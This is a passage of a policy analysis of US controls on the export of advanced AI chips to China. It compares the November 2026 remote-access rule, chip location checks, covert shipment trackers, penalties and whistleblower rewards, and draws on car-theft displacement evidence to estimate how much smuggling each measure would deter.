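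Renting puts the customer at a disadvantage because someone else controls the chips. An operator can end a contract, and the United States can threaten to stop supplying the operator. It has no comparable leverage over a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. So even if smugglers' customers switched to renting and lost no computing power at first, US officials could cut them off more easily later.

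### The rule in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Its stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

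Under the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If the final buyer or user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter needs no licence but must file monthly reports. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to countries that already face tighter US controls, such as those under an arms embargo.

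The rule also requires a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers of eight. If Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia are in one data centre, their total would be roughly 20 times the threshold.

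BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work and data as a single system. Its restrictions also cover later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers and then rented them to a Chinese company above the threshold would need a licence, even if it had taken no part in the original sale. Data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

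Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The threat applies to future purchases because BIS cannot easily take back chips it has already allowed to be exported. It should therefore deter operators that want to expand more than those with no plans to buy more American chips.

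Lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law allowed before the rule. Wiley Rein argues that US export controls did not previously prohibit data centres from providing remote access to users in restricted countries. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". This disagreement could affect whether operators apply for a licence or wait for a court to rule.

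The table compares the rule with location checks under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act.

| Alternative | Effect of the November 2026 rule | Effect of a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold before the checks | Existing data centres need a licence for large Chinese customers | Little, unless the owner installs an update or sells the chip |
| Chips below the control threshold | None | None |
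| Countries under lighter rules | Licences for five more countries, except for US-headquartered buyers | Applies abroad, but Commerce can vary the method |
| Licensed H200 sales to China | Does not end them | Can confirm the country but often not the approved site |
| Chinese-made chips | Restricts some manufacturing abroad | None |
| Remote access | Licences for chips used in large arrangements | None |

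The rule's exemptions include renting below the threshold and, according to Stan, recommendation systems for online shops and social media, although companies such as ByteDance need a lot of computing power for these systems. An exemption based on use is harder to check than one based on quantity, because the same chips can run a recommendation system one week and train a language model the next.

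The exception for US-headquartered companies removes the need for a licence to send chips to the five countries, but it does not lift the control on data centres with Chinese customers, which applies worldwide. For example, an American cloud company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier would need one if it learned that the company would rent enough of the chips to Chinese customers.

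Export controls also do not prohibit companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms within the United States, according to McGuire. One such firm is Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur and reportedly one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. The Chip Security Act would not cover the chips while they were in the United States either. Both the Act and the licence rules could apply once someone exported the chips, but by then they would already have passed through a Chinese-owned company.

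### Did earlier rules move buying?

The clearest example comes from the first controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates to 7 October 2022. Before then, Nvidia could sell the A100 to Chinese customers without a licence. By November 2022 it was offering them the A800, which it had made specifically to satisfy the new rule. The A800 had the same computing speed as the A100 but a slower connection to other chips, so customers lost some performance when linking many chips together but little or none on each chip. A year later, BIS set new limits that covered the A800.

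The October 2023 changes also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere in the world. Three weeks after BIS announced them, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Suppliers then treated Megaspeed as Singaporean and sold it chips without a licence. The transfer may have been an attempt to stay outside the new rule, but companies also change owners for tax or financing reasons, so the timing alone doesn't prove it.

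Relaxing a rule may also have had an effect. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a licence for chips delivered abroad, as they had since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Quartz (2026) describes the concern that, in the intervening year, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without licences. NTD reports that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in that year.

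Data-centre construction is also hard to interpret. Chinese internet companies have been building in South-East Asia for about two years, and ByteDance's TikTok, for example, has a $24.8 billion project in Thailand. A data-centre expert told Yicai Global that the companies wanted both to serve the region's growing online shops and to get round the US chip restrictions. Some of this construction would have happened without export controls, and nobody can tell how much from the dates.

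There is better evidence that buyers act before an expected rule. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS announced the new controls, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted chips. Its sources said buyers feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed would lead to a crackdown. Buyers also feared the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, which the House had passed 369 to 22 in January.

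These accounts come from two or three unnamed people, and some companies had only discussed a purchase. They do not show how many chips were sold. But the motive is more certain than in the Megaspeed case, because the sources describe it directly. The same reaction could be larger before location checks begin, since the Chip Security Act would give buyers about a year's notice, compared with three days under the November rule.

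The first reports since the rule took effect suggest that it is having an impact. Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners that it would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to the insider who spoke to Yicai Global on 28 November. Lenders delayed loans to a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients, saying further checks were needed. Both reactions came within two weeks. Shipments may resume once exporters have licences. If the pause continues, researchers could look for a rise in Chinese orders from countries outside the five, or for more Chinese-made chips in new data centres.

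### How much computing power do the substitutes provide?

The next table uses a hypothetical case in which location checks stop smugglers from delivering 1,000 B200s, or 2,500 H100-equivalents. The table compares the chips by 8-bit speed.

| Substitute | Speed compared with an H100 | Lost computing power replaced by 1,000 chips | Chips needed to replace all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 sold before the checks | 0.33 | 13% | 7,500 |
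| H20 | 0.15 | 6% | 16,700 |
| H200 under licence | 1 | 40% | 2,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 0.5 | 20% | 5,000 |
| Rented B200 | 2.5 | 100% | 1,000 |

The comparison is rough because speed matters more for some tasks than for others. Training a large model requires many fast, well-connected chips, while running one for customers often depends more on memory. An H20 or H200 can therefore be more useful for running models than the table suggests. Weaker chips also need more servers, electricity and networking to do the same work.

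The number of chips can rise while computing power falls. If customers replaced the 1,000 B200s with 1,000 H200s and 1,000 Ascend 950s, they would have twice as many chips but 40% less computing power.

Higher prices also reduce how much computing power a customer can buy, even if the chip model is the same. A customer with $50 million can buy 1,000 chips at $50,000 each. If a new supplier charges $62,500, the same money buys 800.

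## Would location checks deter more diversion than they displace?

Location checks would probably prevent more diversion than they displace, provided that nearly every newly exported chip is subject to them and BIS acts on the results. Total diversion falls if less than 100% of the deterred diversion moves elsewhere. But nobody has measured that share for chips, and the Mexican car-theft estimates alone are consistent with either a net reduction of about two-fifths or none. The effect would depend heavily on how easily Chinese customers could rent computing power to replace the chips that smugglers stopped delivering.

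The final buyers are in China, where American courts cannot reach them. The checks could instead deter the resellers, employees and lenders who help get the chips there.

### How do chips compare with tracked cars?

| | Lojack in the United States | Ford's programme in Mexico | Chips under the Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can offenders tell which units have a check? | No | Usually, from the model | Usually, from the product and export date |
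| What share has one? | About 2% of cars after five years | Every new car of certain models in four states | Nearly all newly exported advanced chips, few older ones |
| Does demand depend on one model? | Partly, where thieves want parts | Apparently, for parts | Mainly on Nvidia, less on one model |
| Do offenders repeat the crime? | Many do | Probably | Large suppliers do, sometimes through new companies |
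| Can anyone recover the item? | Police usually can | That was the service's purpose | Rarely, once it is in China |
| Does anyone act on the signal? | Police did | The recovery service did | BIS might, if it has the staff |

A public mandate would resemble Ford's programme, because smugglers could learn from the regulations which products needed a check. They would also know that most chips exported before the start date had none. In Mexico, similar knowledge led thieves to move some thefts to nearby states without trackers. Smugglers would be a little less certain under the Act than thieves were after Ford's advertising, since Commerce could demand pings from one company and inspections from another.

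The best reason to expect less displacement than in Mexico is that location checks would cover more of the market. Ford's protected models made up only 6.5% of sales in the states with Lojack, and 28 other states had the same models without trackers. Under the Act, a new B200 would need some kind of check in every foreign country. CNAS estimates that Nvidia has 80–95% of the AI chip market, and all the evidence of smuggling CNAS had found by mid-2025 concerned Nvidia's chips. Checks on Nvidia's new chips would therefore reach most of the trade. Smugglers who wanted unchecked chips would have to look for older ones, which their owners may still be using, or weaker ones.

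Those substitutes are worse than the ones available to car thieves. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. That suggests a strong preference for Nvidia, though it may have weakened as Chinese chips improved. But customers can switch between Nvidia models more easily than a garage can switch between car parts. They can also rent chips, an option with no equivalent in the trade in stolen car parts.

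Chip smugglers, like chop shops, repeat the offence. Fortune (2025) describes an alleged ring that sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments before law enforcement stopped its third and fourth. If each shipment had a 25% chance of exposing such a ring, the chance of exposure by the fourth would be 68%. However, CNAS notes that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while exposing one can take years. Losing its premises puts a chop shop out of business, but a broker may be able to start again under another name. Location checks would therefore deter repeat offenders only if investigators could connect a broker's successive companies through their owners, staff or bank accounts.

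Location checks compare least favourably with Lojack on recovery. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, but American agents can seize chips only before they reach China. They sometimes do, and in Operation Gatekeeper they seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Chips are pinged after they are installed, so when one fails to reply, it will usually be too late to seize it. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from consequences for the people involved.

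Location checks deter smuggling only if someone acts on the results, and BIS may lack the staff. An opinion article in CyberScoop points out that the federal government spent $122 million enforcing all export controls in 2025, while one smuggling case involved $2.5 billion in purchases.

Displacement could well exceed Mexico's 18% in the first few years, while unchecked chips are still plentiful and useful. It should then fall as those chips age, unless renting takes their place.

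### Covert trackers in shipments

The United States already has a check that works more like Lojack did there. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips they thought smugglers might divert to China (full report in Maritime Professional, *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said agents used the trackers only in selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. BIS is usually involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes are. American agents have used trackers on other export-controlled goods since at least 1985.

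A tracker works while the servers are in transit, when a ping cannot. Agents may still be able to seize the servers then. They may also learn which warehouses and companies the smugglers use, which could lead them to other shipments. Police in Los Angeles similarly followed one stolen Jeep and found parts from more than 100 cars.

Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers based in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for them, and an affidavit from an American prosecution quotes one alleged conspirator telling another to look carefully. The trackers can still be useful, since Lojack also relied on thieves knowing that it existed but not which cars had it. But a reseller with a warehouse has more time to search than a thief in a stolen car, so hidden trackers probably protect chips less well than they protected cars.

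Lojack also exposed car thieves whether or not anyone suspected them, because car owners chose to install it, while agents put trackers in the shipments of people they already suspect. If agents tracked a random 2% of all shipments, a smuggler who handled 20 would have a 33% chance of receiving at least one tracker. If they track only suspects, a new company that has attracted no suspicion faces almost no risk. Reuters could not establish how often agents use trackers, so nobody outside the agencies can say which case is closer to the truth.

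Random tracking would probably need the manufacturers' help. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* says the government needs a warrant or the company's consent, and a judge is unlikely to issue a warrant for a shipment picked at random. A Reuters source said that agents sometimes rely on administrative approval alone, but that a warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal case. Manufacturers may hesitate to consent. Dell told Reuters it was not aware of any such government programme, and Nvidia has said it does not install secret trackers.

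### An illustration of the net effect

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. For the chips that location checks cover,

net reduction = deterrence × (1 − displaced share)

Deterrence here means the percentage fall in diversion of covered chips. In Mexico, thefts of protected car models fell by 48%, and 18% of that reduction reappeared as thefts in other states. If the same figures held for chips, the net reduction would be 48% × 0.82, or about 39%. If 80% were displaced instead, it would be 48% × 0.20, or just under 10%. Officials who counted only covered chips would see a 48% fall in both cases.

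The Mexican figures are for thefts of cars from streets and car parks, where the profits, penalties and methods all differ from those in chip smuggling. The 18% also leaves out possible displacement to other models. With the two estimates that include this displacement, 54% and 104%, the net reduction would be 22% or none. The 80% is an assumption about a market in which smugglers' customers can easily find substitutes, and does not come from any study.

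Deterrence and displacement also affect each other. A smuggler with a good alternative gives up covered chips more readily, so easy substitutes raise both the measured deterrence and the displaced share. If checks cut diversion of covered chips by 90% and customers replaced 80% of the loss, the net reduction would be 18%, almost twice the figure above.

The formula applies only to covered chips. If those chips would make up half of all smuggled chips without location checks, a 39% net reduction among them would cut total smuggling by about 20%. The formula also leaves out any deterrent effect on smuggling of unchecked chips, which could occur if smugglers were unsure which older chips had received a software update.

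Weighting chips by computing power can greatly change the result. Suppose smugglers would have delivered 1,000 B200s in a year, checks prevent 480 of those deliveries, and customers obtain 384 other chips instead, or 80% of the number lost. The next table compares four possible replacements by 8-bit speed.

| Replacement | Displaced share, counting chips in China | Displaced share of computing power | Net reduction in computing power |
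|---|---|---|---|
| Older A100s | 80% | 11% | 43% |
| Huawei Ascend 950s | 80% | 16% | 40% |
| H200s | 80% | 32% | 33% |
| Rented B200s in another country | 0% | 80% | 10% |

The checks keep most of their effect on computing power if customers replace the lost chips one for one with older or weaker ones, but lose most of it if customers rent instead. The November 2026 rule could stop some of the larger rentals.

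### Whom could the checks deter?

A US indictment poses little threat to a Chinese data centre that buys restricted chips, but the data centre depends on people in other countries to order, pay for and ship the chips. A location check can raise the risk for those people, though much more for some than for others.

Fines work best against companies with assets the United States can reach. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on whistleblower rewards. On a $100 million order that brings a reseller $10 million in profit, the maximum fine is $200 million, so a 5% chance of paying it would cancel the expected profit. If the reseller is a small foreign firm from which BIS could collect only $2 million, the order is profitable even if BIS is certain to find out. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald,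 2025) likewise notes that penalising such firms may require slow negotiations with a foreign government, and that many could not pay a fine in proportion to a large diversion.

Losing access to Nvidia's products may deter a distributor more than a fine would. Suppose a distributor earns $5 million a year from lawful sales and a broker offers it $2 million to divert one order. If exposure would cost the distributor five years of those sales, or $25 million, the offer is unattractive once the chance of exposure is more than 8%. A broker with no lawful business has nothing comparable to lose. Location checks should therefore push smuggling from established sellers to small specialists. This displacement should also reduce the volume smuggled, because an unknown company will find it harder to order thousands of chips at once. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise expects pings to deter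 large data-centre diversions most.

Staff can go to prison even if their employer escapes punishment, and they cannot be sure that their colleagues will stay silent. Willy Sun, a broker and one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony if asked, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. The third defendant, Steven Chang, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Living there does not fully protect suspects, since Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in another case in August, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

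Smugglers also need money, since a single server can cost $400,000, and bank payments leave records. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes one American case in which a front company collected $3.89 million by wire transfer from Chinese accounts, and another in which $176 million moved by wire. A lender that learned a borrower's chips had never responded to a ping could refuse the next loan without waiting for a conviction, much as lenders delayed loans to a Malaysian data-centre company after the November rule. BIS or Nvidia would first have to share the results, which honest customers might resist.

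### How often do smugglers face penalties?

In June 2025, CNAS wrote that China's long history of smuggling American technology had "rarely" led to criminal or civil penalties. It also said that BIS was reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they had known about a violation, although the law allows such fines.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty three years after the chip controls began, in what Click2Houston (2025) described as the first case of its kind. By December 2026, EconoTimes counted five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. These had led to some guilty pleas and judgments, and to a ruling that excluded key evidence. In October 2026, police arrested the head of a California technology company, who faces up to 20 years in prison, over $300 million worth of servers (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

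Punishment is also slow, so a smuggler could complete many deals before facing it. The purchases in the Super Micro case began in 2024, but Liaw is not due in court until May 2027, and a judge will not sentence Sun until September 2027.

The prosecuted cases are probably a small part of the trade. Faisal puts four of them at $974 million, but this total combines money received in one case, exports and attempted exports in another, and alleged shipments in the other two. It also omits a Georgia case involving $170 million worth of servers. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, which would be worth about $15 billion at the Super Micro case's approximate price of $32,000 each. The four cases come to about 6.5% of that, or roughly a fifth if nearly all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China. A much smaller share has led to a sentence, as these figures cover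 cases that have led to charges.

Official totals cover every kind of controlled product. For fiscal year 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported:

- 65 criminal convictions of people and companies
- 2,668 months of imprisonment in total
- 53 civil enforcement actions
- 455 warning letters
- 232 seizures.

Convictions led to an average of about 41 months in prison, far below the 20-year maximum, though the average includes companies and people who received no prison time. Warning letters outnumbered civil actions by almost nine to one. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. The convictions include people who sent firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela, so they are weak evidence of a chip smuggler's odds.

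Deterrence depends on what smugglers believe about those odds. Fortune (2026) quotes messages, now in court records, from the Georgia case in which one defendant allegedly assured another that nobody could use a mere discussion of the deal as evidence against them.

Prices give mixed evidence about whether smugglers expected to be punished. According to CNAS, press reports suggested that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Sellers who expected punishment would presumably have charged a lot more. But CNAS also estimates that three cases produced $140 million in profits, which suggests larger markups. If these are the three 2024 cases that Grunewald describes, which involved nearly 10,000 H100s, the profit was about $14,000 a chip.

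How much extra risk would deter a smuggler depends on the smuggler's profit margin. With a fine of twice the order's value, paid in full, a smuggler who makes 5% on each order should stop when the chance of paying the fine reaches 2.5%, and one who makes 40% should stop when it reaches 20%. Chinese customers might also pay more to keep getting chips. Location checks would then raise prices, so a given budget would buy fewer chips, but some smuggling would continue.

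### Whistleblower rewards

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for information about export violations. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, a month after a House committee approved a matching bill, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10–30% of what the government collected. Foreigners would be eligible, and informants could report anonymously, though BIS might need their names before paying them. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, begin a formal investigation. The reward would be $20 million to $60 million if BIS collected the maximum fine of $200 million on a $100 million order, but $100,000 to $300,000 if it collected only $1 million.

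Rewards resemble hidden trackers because a smuggler cannot tell which employee might report the scheme. If each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 40% with 10 people and 79% with 30. This assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues may not do. But it suggests that rewards, like location checks, would threaten large schemes most, since large schemes need more drivers, accountants and data-centre staff.

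There is some evidence that insiders will come forward. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people in a case involving $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS. The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In one case the SEC paid $83 million to three people who had exposed misconduct at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which then paid $415 million to settle. Grunewald, who supports the bill, says that the programme's effect on lawbreaking needs more study, but that existing work suggests it reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading.

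Financial firms under the SEC's authority can usually pay their fines, but many chip resellers are small foreign companies that could not, so their employees might expect little or no reward for reporting violations. The bill also disqualifies most people who learned of a violation through compliance or audit work, unless they reported it internally at least 120 days earlier or another exception applies. This rule protects companies' own reporting systems, but a smuggler could ship many chips in 120 days.

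Critics may also doubt that more tips would help BIS, which struggles to follow up the leads it has. IAPS replies that an insider can supply evidence and context as well as a suspicion, that BIS received 23% more funding for fiscal 2026, and that the bill would let BIS spend some of the fines on investigations. The first reply is the most convincing, because a tip that names the buyer, the warehouse and the next shipment could save months of work.

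### Comparing five measures

The displacement ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Measure | Coverage | Can smugglers see it? | Where diversion might move | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pings | Nearly all new advanced chips abroad, once they are running | Yes, by product | Older chips and renting | Moderate, perhaps high at first |
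| Covert shipment trackers | Selected shipments in transit | They know the method but not the shipments | Companies that nobody suspects yet | Low |
| Unannounced inspections | A small share of sites | Not the date | Places that inspectors seldom visit | Low to moderate |
| Whistleblower rewards | Any violation that an insider knows about | No | Smaller groups and firms without US assets | Low |
| Country licensing | Advanced chips sent to listed countries, with exceptions | Yes | Other countries and US-based buyers | High |

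Country licensing would probably displace the most diversion, because anyone can look up which countries need a licence. After Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States tightened its controls, shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, according to customs data that CNAS cites. Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan also began importing far more from American chip companies. These increases show that traders used other routes, but not how much of the earlier direct trade stopped altogether.

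The November 2026 rule added five countries that smugglers have used, so it could displace less smuggling in the short run if the smugglers have no other established route. But licences do not cover sales inside the United States. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia.

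Even so, licensing, unlike the other measures, lets officials refuse a suspicious order before it ships, without having to detect a crime. In the California case, the declared destinations were Malaysia and Singapore. Shipments to those countries did not require licences at the time but usually do now.

Inspections cover few sites, but each can be more effective if it is unannounced. Prosecutors allege that defendants in the Super Micro case prepared to deceive Commerce inspectors just before a visit, which suggests that they knew it was coming. An unannounced visit would have given them less time to prepare. Surprise visits would also worry buyers whom BIS had never inspected if those buyers believed they might be next, but it will be hard to keep them believing that while a handful of officers cover most of Asia. According to CNAS, Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese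 governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, so inspectors have to find problems while the chips are still in a transit country.

Mandatory pings have the widest coverage and would work best combined with licensing. CNAS proposes that BIS require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing them. A data centre in Malaysia that wanted another 5,000 chips would then have to account for the 5,000 it already had. Honest buyers would have a reason to keep answering the pings, and buyers who stopped would risk being refused more chips, even if BIS could never collect a fine from them. Mandatory pings should also reduce displacement to other countries, since they would apply even in countries where licences did not.

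Trackers and whistleblower rewards would fill gaps that pings leave. A tracker can follow a shipment before the chips are running. An employee can report that a data centre is renting to a forbidden customer, that someone has moved older chips that lack location checks, or that a licence application contains false statements. Senator Tim Scott listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as separate ways round the controls when he opened the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Of the five measures, only whistleblower rewards could generate leads on all three.

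The measures also rely on the same investigators. If BIS could pursue only 50 leads a year and pings produced 500, another 200 tips from employees would not increase the number of investigations. The tips could still help BIS choose which leads to pursue. A buyer with 300 chips that don't respond to pings may just be waiting for electricity, and an anonymous accusation may be false, but BIS would have good reason to start with a buyer flagged by both pings and tips.
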